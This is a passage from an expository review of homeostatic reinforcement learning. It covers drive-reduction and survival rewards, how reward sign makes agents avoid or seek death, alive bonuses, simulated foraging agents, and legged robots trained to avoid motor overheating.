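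The logarithm makes the agent somewhat more cautious than maximising survival would require. Suppose one action always gives a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and another gives either 100 or 30 per cent with equal probability. The second action gives a better chance overall, 65 per cent, but the agent prefers the first because its average reward is higher, at −0.51 against −0.60. An agent that maximises Yoshida's reward is maximising a lower bound on its probability of survival, not the probability itself.

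A warning based only on charge can also come too late. If the nearest charger is 12 points of charge away, a robot with 10 points left is still running but can no longer reach it. *Medical Dead-ends* calls such a state a *dead-end*, and its method estimates how likely each treatment is to lead a patient into one. These estimates are learned from records of past treatment, so the deaths of earlier patients can help protect later patients.

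*Leave no Trace* (2017) describes a way for a robot to turn back before it gets stuck. The robot has one policy for its task and another for returning to its starting state. Before the robot acts, the program checks the value that the return policy assigns to the action. If the value is too low, the robot may not be able to get back, so the return policy takes over. This is meant to reduce how often a person has to rescue the robot. The method isn't guaranteed to prevent every accident, because the robot has to learn the value estimates from experience.

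### Prediction and selection

An agent with a model of its own body can foresee some dangers without approaching them. Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that know how their internal state changes but not where resources are, and note that people can similarly predict when they will be hungry. A robot that has only run between 80 and 50 per cent charge might learn that it uses 1 percentage point a minute and calculate, at 50 per cent, that its battery will be empty in 50 minutes. If it also has the drive formula, it can work out how bad an empty battery would be without having experienced one.

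Such a prediction can fail when the charge is low, which is when the agent most needs it to be right. The battery might lose its last 10 points much faster than the rest, and the agent wouldn't discover this by driving only above 50 per cent.

Selection across a population can produce caution without any individual learning about death. Suppose half of a group of robots avoid stairs, and in each generation one in ten of the others falls and breaks. If engineers replace the broken robots with copies of randomly chosen survivors, the careless share drops from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent after 20 generations. Caution spreads through copies of robots that never fell. Evolution may similarly have given animals their warning signals, and Yoshida suggests it could supply the survival probabilities in his formula.

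### When dying earns more than living

Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence result implies that penalising deviation and rewarding drive reduction favour the same policy for an agent that never dies, but the two rewards can favour opposite policies if the agent can die.

Suppose an agent dies when its deviation from the setpoint reaches 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the drive equals the deviation. The agent starts with a deviation of 0.2 and can either hold it there forever or let it rise in five equal steps, through 0.36, 0.52, 0.68 and 0.84, to 1. The table shows the total discounted reward for each option.

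| Reward at each step | Hold at 0.2 forever | Run down and die |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the deviation | −20 | −3.3 |
| Fall in deviation | 0 | −0.78 |

With the penalty, the agent does better by dying. Living brings a penalty of 0.2 at every step forever, whereas dying brings a larger penalty for five steps and none afterwards. Since a terminal state has a value of zero, death is worth the same as staying exactly at the setpoint forever.

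With drive-reduction reward, the agent should live. Holding steady costs nothing, and the agent that runs down never gets back what it lost on the way. In the algebra, the fatal deviation D₅ appears only once, as −γ⁴D₅, because there is no later step in which it could count in the agent's favour. That single term equals an endless series:

−γ⁴D₅ = −(1 − γ) × (γ⁴D₅ + γ⁵D₅ + γ⁶D₅ + …)

Death therefore lowers the agent's total reward as much as staying at the fatal deviation forever would. A designer who prefers the penalty can get the same effect by subtracting 100 instead of 1 at the last step, since a deviation of 1 that lasts forever has a discounted total of 100. The total for dying then becomes about −98, much worse than −20.

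A penalty doesn't always make dying the better option. In this example, living would be better if the agent could keep its deviation below about 0.03. Yoshida's survival reward is also never positive, yet his agent learned to live, probably because the penalties for living were so small. Within 5 points of the ideal charge, the penalty was at most 0.025 per step, which adds up to no more than 0.5 over an endless life at his discount factor of 0.95. Eating poison would have brought an immediate penalty of 0.69, with only an even chance of ending the episode.

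Drive-reduction reward does not always favour life either, because the reward an agent loses by dying depends on how far it is from its setpoint when it dies. A robot that charges its battery to the setpoint and then falls down the stairs keeps all the reward it has earned, and it could not have earned more by living longer. Its total reward is the same as if its battery had stayed at the setpoint forever. To make the robot avoid the fall, the designer has to add a separate penalty for falling or count every death as a large deviation from the setpoint.

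The program also has to handle resets correctly. If it treats the change from a deviation of 1 back to 0.2 as a fall in drive, the agent receives a reward of 0.8 for being restarted. The total reward for running down then rises from −0.78 to about −0.02, so the agent is barely penalized for dying.

In 2021, Yoshida and colleagues compared rewards for training a simulated body with continuous low-level control of its movements, and drive-reduction reward did best. This may be partly because it penalizes death. It also gives a more immediate learning signal, which could explain the result even if the agent rarely died.

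### Alive bonuses and the ends of episodes

Many simulated walking tasks include an *alive bonus*, a fixed positive reward for every step before the robot falls. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1, staying upright forever earns a discounted total of 100, and falling after ten steps earns about 9.6. The bonus has to outweigh any penalties. If movement carried a penalty of 1.5 per step, each step would bring −0.5 overall, and the robot would do best to fall immediately.

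Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a reward can contain an unintended alive bonus. They studied *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In the methods they examined, a network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the program converts D into a reward.

One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode even when its actions don't resemble the expert's. It may circle near the expert's path instead of finishing the task. Another formula, log(D), is always negative, so an agent may score highest by ending the episode quickly. A third can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training because the discriminator can easily tell the untrained agent from the expert. As a result, agents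 often learned to end their episodes early.

The clearest evidence comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards without falling. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that directly copied the expert's actions. The standard Hopper task gives 1 point per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that only kept its balance would score about the same. The agent had learned self-preserving behaviour from a constant reward and a rule that ended the episode when it fell.

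The same bias did harm when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, and with the always-positive reward it failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by having the discriminator also assign a reward to the terminal state, and counting that reward for every step after the episode ended. The agent can then earn a high reward for an ending that resembles the expert's and a low one for a fall the expert never had. Like drive-reduction reward, this method gives death a lasting negative or positive value instead of an automatic zero.

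### The sign of the reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves similar results for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because its calculations are impossible to carry out in full, but it serves as a mathematical model of general intelligence.

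"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines death as the point at which the environment stops sending the agent observations and rewards. For an agent that maximises reward, the paper shows that this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero, even if no designer specified that reward. An agent that already knows how its environment works, and whose rewards are never negative, avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as some other action is worth more than zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

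Shifting every reward by the same amount can therefore reverse the agent's choice. Suppose staying alive brings 0.4 per step, which is worth 40 in total when the discount factor γ is 0.99, while dying is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −60, but dying is still worth 0 because a dead agent receives no more rewards. If the agent could never die, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 100 and leave the best one unchanged. The agent avoids or seeks death depending on whether its rewards are above or below zero, so its self-preservation could disappear without any change in its abilities or body.

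Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, because an agent capable enough to be dangerous would also be able to destroy itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks.

Their analysis also shows how survival can mislead an agent that has to learn about its environment. Suppose the agent starts out believing that it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one with a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. Each step it survives is evidence for the safe world, and the only observation that could correct it is its own death. After 20 steps, it puts the probability of the dangerous world at about 11 per cent, even if that is the world it lives in. The calculation is the same as for the robots and the stairs, where selection made the population more cautious, but here surviving makes the agent more confident.

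In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it takes falls to zero, but it can still predict that other actions would kill it. If it predicts that stepping off a cliff is fatal, it never takes the step, so it never gets the evidence of surviving that would lead it to revise the prediction.

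## Do simulated agents learn to keep themselves alive?

Simulated agents trained on rewards based on their internal state have learned to find food, avoid poison, walk, and search again when their food moves. In some experiments, researchers also measured how long the agents lived and compared them with agents of a different design. In others, the agent could not die, or the researchers reported what it did but not how long it survived.

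### Choosing between several needs

An agent that needs both food and water has to learn which to look for first. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, propose giving a robot a set of drives whose priorities change during its life. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, describe the reward as a weighted sum of the drives, each running from 0 (total dissatisfaction) to 1 (satiation). Resources that are harder to reach get a higher weight. Each move also carries a fixed penalty for every drive whose resource the robot does not consume.

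Suppose food is scarce and has a weight of 2, while water has a weight of 1. A meal that raises satisfaction by 0.3 adds 0.6 to the weighted sum, and a drink with the same effect adds 0.3, so a robot that is equally hungry and thirsty should eat first. Laurencon and colleagues left such weights out of their agents because an agent that explores can learn for itself which resources are hard to get.

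In *Hedonic Value* (2013), Cos, Cañamero and colleagues tested a simulated agent that had to manage its nutrition, stamina and restlessness. To survive, it had to keep the first two within bounds. The agent wandered until it met an object, then chose to eat, shelter or interact. A choice helped only if the object allowed it, so trying to eat a shelter achieved nothing.

The agent learned with an *actor-critic* algorithm. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current state, and the actor selects the behaviour. When an outcome is better than predicted, the algorithm raises both the prediction and the actor's preference for that behaviour.

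The reward was the fall in drive divided by the drive that remained, and a further factor made it larger when objects were rare. Without that factor, and with a single drive, a meal that lowered the drive from 0.9 to 0.7 would give a reward of about 0.29, and one that lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 would give 2. The less hungry agent thus gets seven times as much reward from the same meal, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's rule gives more to the hungrier agent.

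This formula also lacks a safeguard in Keramati and Gutkin's reward, which stops an agent from gaining reward by repeatedly depleting and restoring its internal state. Here, the agent loses 0.67 when its drive rises from 0.1 to 0.3 but gains 2 when the drive falls back to 0.1, so it could increase its total reward by repeating these changes. Cos and colleagues limited the opportunity by ending each training cycle once the agent reached a comfortable internal state.

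The agent was simulated 20 times in each of three worlds. In the ideal world, it met an object about every two steps, and every object served all three needs. In the abundant world, it met one every three or four steps, and half the objects were food and half were shelters. In the scarce world, it met one about every ten steps, and each object served only one need. After training, the agent took an average of 11 behaviours (the fewest possible) to satisfy its needs in the ideal world, 18 in the abundant world and 26 in the scarce world.

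The agent also learned different strategies in different worlds. In the ideal world, its choice matched its most urgent need 72 per cent of the time, up from about 20 per cent at the start. It could not have done much better than 87 per cent, because it chose at random a fifth of the time. In the scarce world, it mostly used whatever the nearest object offered. This makes sense because an agent that turns down food to wait for a shelter can expect to wait about 40 steps.

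Cos and colleagues measured how efficiently the agent met its needs and how low its drives stayed, rather than how long it lived. They compared its choices with two simple rules, one that always served the most urgent need and one that always used the nearest object. They claim that varying the reward with need and scarcity helps agents adapt, but a comparison with an agent trained on a fixed reward would have tested this better.

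### Learning what is edible

With Yoshida's survival reward, the agent must discover for itself which objects are food, as it did in the nine-square grid. Later agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable in several environments, including some they perceived as images.

Images make the problem harder because nothing in a picture marks an object as edible. The agent has to connect a pattern of pixels with a change in its internal state that comes only after it eats.

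According to Yoshida, Ashby's homeostat could not be scaled up because it searched for settings at random. A machine with 10 two-way switches has about 1,000 possible settings, but one with 30 has more than a billion. A learning agent can instead use each change in reward to decide what to try next.

### Moving through continuous space

In 2021, Laurencon and colleagues simulated an agent in a continuous two-dimensional space rather than a grid world, where agents move from square to square and time passes in equal steps. The agent could walk, run, turn, sleep and consume resources. When a resource was close and in view, it could also choose a ready-made sequence of movements that led there. The resources never ran out and stayed in fixed places, so the agent could show what it had learned by going straight back to them.

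The agent's body also changed when it did nothing, because it used up its resources continuously and had to keep replacing them. Laurencon and colleagues point out that in Keramati and Gutkin's original model, an inactive agent's internal state stays fixed, so it could reach its setpoint and then stop. Walking and running tired the new agent's muscles, and going too long without sleep caused a second kind of fatigue. Above certain thresholds, it could no longer run, then no longer walk, and extreme sleep fatigue left it able only to sleep.

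Laurencon and colleagues also made the discount depend on elapsed time instead of the number of actions. With a discount factor of 0.9 per action, a meal reached in ten short steps counts for 35 per cent of its value, while one reached in a single long stride counts for 90 per cent, even if both journeys take the same time. In the continuous version, the reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling, and the proof that maximising reward also minimises deviation still holds.

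The agent had its drive function from the start. It trained one neural network to predict how each action would change its body and surroundings, and a second to predict its total future deviation, discounted over time, starting from any place and internal state. To choose an action, the agent used the first network to predict each option's immediate effects and the second to estimate whether those effects would lead to more or less deviation later. It also took some actions at random.

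After training, Laurencon and colleagues mapped the deviation that the second network predicted for an agent that lacked one resource and was at its setpoint for everything else. The prediction was lower near the missing resource. They repeated this for four resources, and the places the agent valued changed with what it needed. This is good evidence that need affected the agent's estimates, but the maps do not show how long it could keep itself alive.

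In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) tracked an agent's internal state as it learned. The agent regulated its levels of two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2, and began with very little of either. While it explored, both levels fell below zero. By 6,000 iterations, it was beginning to reach the first setpoint, and by 8,000 it was approaching the second. By 14,000, its behaviour had settled into direct trips between the two resources.

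A body can't hold a negative amount of food, and an animal would have died before reaching that point. Laurencon and colleagues deliberately kept the simulation running because they regard homeostasis as a continuous process, and they contrast their approach with experiments that end when the internal state strays too far. The agent in the 2024 experiment therefore learned to regulate itself after a period that a real body would not have survived. The experiment also had no comparison agent, so it can't show whether drive reduction worked better than a simple reward for eating.

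### Learning to walk to food

Walking to food is harder when an agent has to control its own legs. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints. Twenty times a second, a neural network set the turning force at each joint. Its inputs included the animal's posture, joint movements and levels of two nutrients, red and blue, as well as the direction and distance of nearby food. The animal's walled area contained ten red and ten blue food balls, and it ate a ball by bringing its torso close to it.

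Each nutrient had a setpoint of 0, and the animal died if either level fell below −1 or rose above 1. In the basic version, both levels fell by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball raised the level of the nutrient matching its colour by 0.1. An animal that started at its setpoints and ate nothing would starve after about five and a half minutes of simulated time. It could also die from overeating, since about ten balls of one colour in quick succession would take that nutrient from its setpoint to its upper limit.

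The drive was the sum of the two squared deviations, and the reward was 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for leaning and using force. A ball that brought one nutrient from −0.1 back to 0 earned 1 point, while leaning by 30 degrees subtracted about 0.0014 points per step. The reward did not depend on speed or distance. The animal learned to walk because it could not otherwise reach food, although the posture penalty helped it learn to stay upright.

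In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues describe whole-body movement as a side effect of controlling internal states, and report that it also appeared in another 2024 simulation. Yoshida and colleagues' 2021 comparison of rewards suggests that it matters whether the reward is tied to need. According to Laurencon and colleagues, a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour in that study. Such a reward, like the Auckland robot's +100 for docking, does not depend on need.

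In their 2024 experiment, Yoshida and colleagues also tested how metabolism affects behaviour by training simulated animals with three different metabolisms on the same reward. In the basic version, the two nutrients were independent, and the animals chose whichever food they lacked. In the second, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other, and the animals ate only when they were short of both. In the third, one nutrient never changed, so the animals had no reason to control how much of it they ate. The resulting patterns of total food intake resembled three that biologists have observed in real animals.

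After training, Yoshida and colleagues froze the policies and changed the food so that red and blue balls contained the same mixture of both nutrients, in proportions that varied between tests. Each test lasted 8,000 steps, or nearly seven minutes, which is longer than an animal with the basic metabolism could survive without food.

At one extreme, each ball contained 0.08 of red nutrient and 0.02 of blue. An animal with the basic metabolism could survive this diet by accepting a shortage of blue and a moderate surplus of red. Starting from its setpoints, it would need to eat between 11 and 27 balls, spread evenly over the test. If it ate enough to keep blue at its setpoint, it would die of excess red in about two minutes.

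The trained animals tended to make this second mistake. When they were short of blue nutrient, they kept collecting blue balls, even though those balls now contained mostly red nutrient. They had learned to link a colour with a need, and with learning switched off they couldn't revise that link. This resembles the test in which an experimenter moves a robot's charger, except that here the old response could be fatal.

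Yoshida and colleagues calculated the animals' food intake only from those that survived the full 8,000 steps. In a further experiment, they trained animals with different weights on the two nutrients, up to 16 to 1. They left some food mixtures out of the results because fewer than 10 of the 20 test animals survived. The published intake curves therefore cover only survivors and may make the learned behaviour look safer than it was.

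Raising the weight on blue also increased the animals' average error in red, because the reward penalised that error less. But the viability bounds stayed the same, so too much or too little red was still just as deadly. An animal could therefore follow its reward closely and still take a serious risk with the nutrient with the lower weight.

### Fighting and building in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that researchers use to test learning agents. The player has levels of health, food, water and energy. The last three run down over time, and the player loses health if one of them is empty or a monster attacks. Eating, drinking and sleeping restore food, water and energy, and the player dies when health reaches zero. Under the standard reward, the player earns a point for each of 22 achievements, such as drinking water or defeating a zombie, the first time they complete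 it in an episode.

*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* replaced goals of this kind with the single aim of keeping the agent's internal state stable. The agents learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. The study presents these skills as emerging from homeostasis, but Crafter's rules made some much more likely than others.

Eating and drinking are the least surprising behaviors, because each directly raises a level that the player needs. Fighting is also easy to discover, because in Crafter the same action lets a player drink from a lake, hit a cow for food or strike a zombie, depending on what the player is facing. An agent that has learned to hit cows can easily try the same action on a zombie. If it regulates its health, every blow from a zombie brings a negative reward, and killing the zombie prevents further blows.

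Building a shelter takes more steps. The player can place stone with a single action, but first has to collect wood, make a table, use it to make a pickaxe and mine the stone. None of these steps immediately restores food, water or energy. The benefit comes later, when a wall keeps zombies away while the player sleeps and would take more damage from an attack than when awake. To learn this sequence from homeostatic reward, an agent would have to connect mining stone with the later absence of an attack.

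A simpler possible explanation is that an agent that often places stones at random will sometimes block a zombie by accident, and learning will then strengthen the habit. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by removing the zombies after training and letting the agent continue to learn. If it built shelters for protection, it should gradually stop. They could also check whether it builds mainly before it sleeps, when a shelter is most useful. Either way, the game supplied the danger, the building materials, and a ready-made action for placing them.

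### One learner or several

An agent with several needs can learn one policy for all of them or use a separate learner for each. Dulberg and colleagues compared these designs in 2023. Yoshida and colleagues describe the second design as a set of independent sub-agents that each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the next action. They report that this design improved efficiency in complex environments. According to Laurencon and colleagues, the sub-agents learned distinct policies from separate parts of the reward.

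This division is easy if the drive is the sum of the squared gaps, because the fall in drive is then also a sum, with one part for each need. Suppose a meal reduces the squared hunger gap by 0.3 while the squared thirst gap grows by 0.1. The hunger learner receives 0.3, the thirst learner receives −0.1, and together they receive the same 0.2 that a single learner would. If the drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoint, the reward does not divide this way, because the needs interact.

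Dulberg and colleagues credit "multiple selves" with helping agents explore. One likely reason is that meeting one need can serve as exploration for another. Suppose an agent knows where to find water but not food. As it drinks, its thirst falls and its hunger grows, until the hunger learner takes control and leads it somewhere new. The thirst learner can update its own estimates from what happens there, even though it did not choose the trip. A single learner may need random actions to get the same variety of experience. Cos and colleagues, for example, made a fifth of their agent's choices random.

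Separate learners can also overestimate the value of a position when their goals conflict. If food is at one end of a corridor and water is at the other, the hunger learner may value the middle as though the agent will go straight to the food, while the thirst learner values it as though the agent will go straight to the water. The agent can't do both, so their combined estimate is too high. A single learner can estimate the value of a route that visits both places.

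*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* reports a related division in agents that did not start with separate learners. The researchers used optimal control in simple worlds and evolutionary search in two-dimensional ones to find behaviour that kept all the needs close to their setpoints. This behaviour could be broken down into a few simpler policies, each serving one need, and the agent's internal state determined which policy was active. When resources were sparse, an agent would stock up on one before looking for another. This suggests that dividing behaviour by need can be a good solution even if a designer doesn't build the division in.

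### Adapting within one life

The four-legged animals could not adjust when the contents of their food changed. Yoshida's 2025 experiment trained agents for a simpler change, in which food moved between three places. Training an agent to keep adapting through its memory is called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

An agent could die from too much energy as well as too little. If an agent at its setpoint knew where the food was and tried to eat at every step, it would gain about 0.06 energy per step on average and die after about 17 steps. To survive, it had to find the food and rest often enough. Yoshida ended each run after 2,000 steps if the agent was still alive.

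The food had a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step, so an agent that lived for 2,000 steps could expect about 20 moves. Even the correct place gave nothing 10 per cent of the time, so an agent that found no food couldn't be sure the food had moved. If an agent has just eaten at a place and then finds nothing there, the chance that the food has moved is about 9 per cent. The chance rises to about 53 per cent after two failures in a row and about 92 per cent after three. An agent must leave at some point or it will starve, but if it leaves after every failure, it will often abandon good food.

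An agent can make this judgement only if it has information about what it just tried and what happened. Agents with a memory and a record of their previous action could therefore cope with moving food better than those that received only their current energy level. Yoshida also trained agents that received the previous reward directly. On average over 20 training runs, these agents did best and quickly reached the 2,000-step limit.

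The agents that had a memory but did not receive the reward came in two versions. One received only the latest energy reading, and the other received the last four and did better. The reward depends on the difference between two successive energy levels, so a network that receives both can calculate something close to the reward. A network that receives one reading at a time has to remember the previous level.

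This is the clearest survival result among these experiments because Yoshida measured how long the agents lived while the same threat returned many times. The result is narrow, though, because food had also moved throughout training, among the same three places and with the same chance of a move. The agents learned to search when food disappeared, but the experiment did not test whether they could cope with poison or with food in a fourth place.

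### Few variables, quick feedback and free resets

These agents regulated only a few quantities: one energy level in Yoshida's 2025 experiment, two nutrients in the four-legged animals, and four resources in Laurencon and colleagues' 2021 agent. Yoshida and colleagues note that a household robot might have to manage its charge and temperature, replace worn parts, and also do the housework. Laurencon and colleagues warn that having many internal variables can make it hard for their algorithm to settle on a good policy.

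The designers also chose the setpoints. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, changing a setpoint could abruptly change which strategy was best, even though the environment stayed the same. An agent's foraging strategy may therefore depend as much on the setpoint its designer chose as on the dangers of its environment.

When the four-legged animal ate a ball, its nutrient level rose at the next step, a twentieth of a second later. Between meals, its levels fell at every step, so the reward kept changing with its condition. Because feedback was so quick, the animal did not need something like the taste-based estimate in Keramati and Gutkin's model. An animal needs such an estimate if it feels the full effect of a meal only hours later, since it may have done many other things in the meantime.

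The four-legged animals could also die repeatedly during training, because the program supplied a new body after every death. They trained for up to 150 million steps, equivalent to 2,500 full lives of 50 minutes each. A single physical robot working at the same speed would have to run continuously for about 87 days to collect that much experience, and someone would have to repair or replace it after each fatal mistake.

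## Has a physical robot learned to recharge or protect itself from reward?

Rewards have helped physical robots forage for batteries and keep their motors from overheating. In the best-measured recent case, a four-legged robot carried a 5-kilogram load for almost three hours, whereas the same model of robot overheated in 19 minutes with an ordinary learned gait. But the robot learned its policy in simulation, and it walked until its battery was flat. There is much less evidence that a physical robot has learned, from its own experience, to recharge because it needs energy.

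### Foraging for battery packs

The Cyber Rodents were small wheeled robots that could recharge from battery packs they found on the floor. Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist, used them to study learning and evolution in agents that have to preserve and reproduce themselves. He and Eiji Uchibe described the project in a 2005 article.

Each robot was 22 centimetres long. According to *Adaptive Systems Group*, a page from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), it had a camera system with a view in all directions, infrared sensors that served as whiskers, and a three-colour light for signalling. The robots could also exchange "genes" (programs or data) through infrared ports, so selection could work alongside learning.

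The designers built in the ability to capture a battery pack and draw current from it, so a robot did not have to discover how to charge, but it still had to find and reach a pack. A reward for each capture could teach it to do this even if the reward did not depend on its battery level.

MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* describes a visit to the laboratory, where the robots received rewards for achieving simple goals. Some were foraging for fresh batteries, while another sat still. Doya called the inactive robot lazy: "It doesn't expend energy to get a reward." The article added that this robot probably wouldn't last long.

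A robot rewarded only for capturing battery packs gets little reward for moving if it rarely meets one early in training. A drive-reduction reward wouldn't necessarily help, because until the robot finds its first pack, sitting still drains the battery most slowly and so brings the smallest penalty at each step. With either reward, the robot has to use energy exploring before it can learn to forage.

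### Homeostatic rewards outside simulation

Naoto Yoshida, who took his master's degree under Doya, has since worked on robots whose motivation comes from the state of their own bodies. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues cite his 2024 preprint with Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, as showing that homeostatic reinforcement learning can operate in real-world systems. They do not say there which internal quantities the robot regulated or how long it kept them within bounds, so the citation does not show how well the method keeps a robot running.

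A physical robot's internal state can also be largely fictional. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, researchers trained a decision model in simulation and then ran it on Mini, a social robot. Mini could become hungry, thirsty, bored or fatigued. Each deficit started at 50 units, which gave the robot a well-being score of 50 out of 100. In a 300-step run, Mini kept its score around 90. It could not reach 100 because it could correct only one deficit at a time while the others grew.

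The result shows that a policy for balancing several needs can carry over from simulation to a real robot. But Mini's hunger and thirst were numbers in a program, unconnected to its battery, so ignoring them would have lowered its well-being score without cutting power to its motors.

The review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes a common design for robots of this kind. Each drive influences behaviour only above a set activation level, much like the 20 per cent threshold in a docking rule. The robot's motivation is then the strength of the drive plus a bonus for a relevant object nearby. With an activation level of 20, a hunger of 15 produces no motivation, while a hunger of 30 with food worth 10 in view gives a motivation of 40. The robot then has to learn which behaviour best restores its well-being.

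Other designers have built more of the motivation into the robot's architecture. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) gave different kinds of simulated pleasure to an autonomous robot that had to survive in its environment. Pleasure improved the robot's viability and made its behaviour more flexible, even when the pleasure was unrelated to satisfying a need. A signal can therefore help a robot survive without measuring how close the robot is to failure.

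### Learning a cooler way to walk

A walking robot can overheat long before its battery runs out. The Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, has twelve joint motors and shuts down when any one of them reaches about 86 °C. A Go2 using the manufacturer's controller and carrying no load walked at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room for about two hours before it shut down, with charge left in its battery. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find a gait that would prevent this overheating.

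A motor's temperature changes too slowly for a penalty on hot motors to guide learning. A training episode lasts only a few seconds. If a change of gait adds 10 watts of heat to a motor, the motor is about half a degree warmer after 20 seconds, although it will eventually settle about 20 degrees higher. Over the few seconds that a learning algorithm compares, the two gaits therefore earn almost the same reward.

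Battery charge presents the same problem, because a battery that lasts 174 minutes loses only about 0.2 per cent of its charge in 20 seconds. Yoshida's simulated four-legged animals got much quicker feedback.

Ségas and colleagues solved the problem by basing the reward on a prediction of how hot each motor would eventually get. A motor stops getting hotter when it loses heat as fast as it produces it, so its final temperature depends on how the robot is walking. They built a thermal model with one temperature for each motor and one for the body, and fitted it to two runs of more than four hours on a single robot. From about a second of joint movement, the model calculates the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept walking that way. On twelve held-out runs, including some on a second robot, the model's typical error was just under 1 °C.

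The reward converts each predicted temperature into a score x, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C. It then combines the twelve scores into a penalty:

penalty = (Σ xᵖ / 12)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Ségas and colleagues used p = 20, so the hottest motors largely determine the result. The table shows why this matters for two invented gaits.

| Predicted final temperatures | Penalty with p = 1 | Penalty with p = 20 |
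|---|---|---|
| All twelve motors at 60 °C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eleven motors at 50 °C, one at 90 °C | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The second gait scores better on the average because it produces less heat overall, but it would shut the robot down. The penalty with p = 20 favours the first gait. Likewise, a reward for saving energy does not reliably prevent overheating, because an efficient gait can still overload one joint.

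Ségas and colleagues trained the policy in simulation on slopes and stairs, with loads of up to 5 kilograms. They added the thermal penalty after 5,000 rounds of training, once the simulated robots could cross the terrain. They also removed an earlier reward for keeping the body at a given height. The policy learned to hold the body high anyway, because straighter legs put less strain on the calf motors.

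They then tested the new policy on real robots. Carrying 5 kilograms, the Go2 walked 10 kilometres in 174 minutes before the battery ran down, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown limit. With the comparison gait, also trained by reinforcement learning but without a thermal reward, the robot covered 1.1 kilometres in 19 minutes. The room was slightly warmer for the new policy, at 26 °C against 22 °C, so the conditions did not favour it. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, carrying no load, the robot completed 47 laps on one battery with the new policy but overheated after 25 with the comparison gait.

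This is strong evidence that a reward can produce self-preserving behaviour that works on a physical robot. The robot walks in a way that suits its motors, but the policy receives no temperature reading, so it can't adjust the walk to how hot they are. If an experimenter warmed one motor beforehand, the policy couldn't detect it.

### Letting the robot sense its temperature

Another group did include motor temperature among the policy's inputs. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), the reward penalises the policy when a motor warms too fast given how close it is to its temperature limit. The permitted rate is a constant times the number of degrees left before the limit. With a constant of 0.01 per second, for example, a motor 20 degrees below its limit could warm by 0.2 degrees per second without a penalty, but one 2 degrees below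 could warm by only 0.02 degrees per second.

According to Ségas and colleagues, this reward allowed a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, to carry 3 kilograms for 27 minutes instead of 7. Learning was still difficult because the temperature changed slowly, so the researchers started the simulated robots near the temperature limit. With the resulting policy, the robot tended to walk cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made slopes and stairs harder.

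*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) tried to reduce this caution by training in two stages. In the second, the robot learns to adjust its gait according to how hot its motors are. In principle, such a robot can walk normally when it is cool and protect itself when it is hot, which is closer to how a drive works than a fixed gait is. We can't tell from these results which approach protects the motors better, because the robots and loads differed.

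### When to charge and what charging is for

None of these walking policies would take the robot to a charger. To recharge, a robot has to decide when to stop working, and it can learn this without learning what charging is for. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot had recharging as a built-in action, so it only had to learn when to choose it.

Suppose a drone earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers. At 30 per cent charge, it can make one more delivery or return to its charger. The delivery normally uses 20 percentage points of charge, but one time in ten a headwind makes the drone run out of power and crash. Ignoring later deliveries, if a crash carries a penalty of 5, the delivery is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so the drone should make it. If the penalty is 20, the delivery is worth −1.1, and the drone should recharge. The drone can learn how often headwinds occur, but the right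 choice also depends on the crash penalty, which the designer sets.

In this example, the battery affects the reward only when it runs out. A designer can also include the charge level in the reward itself. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives a general formula for this:

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

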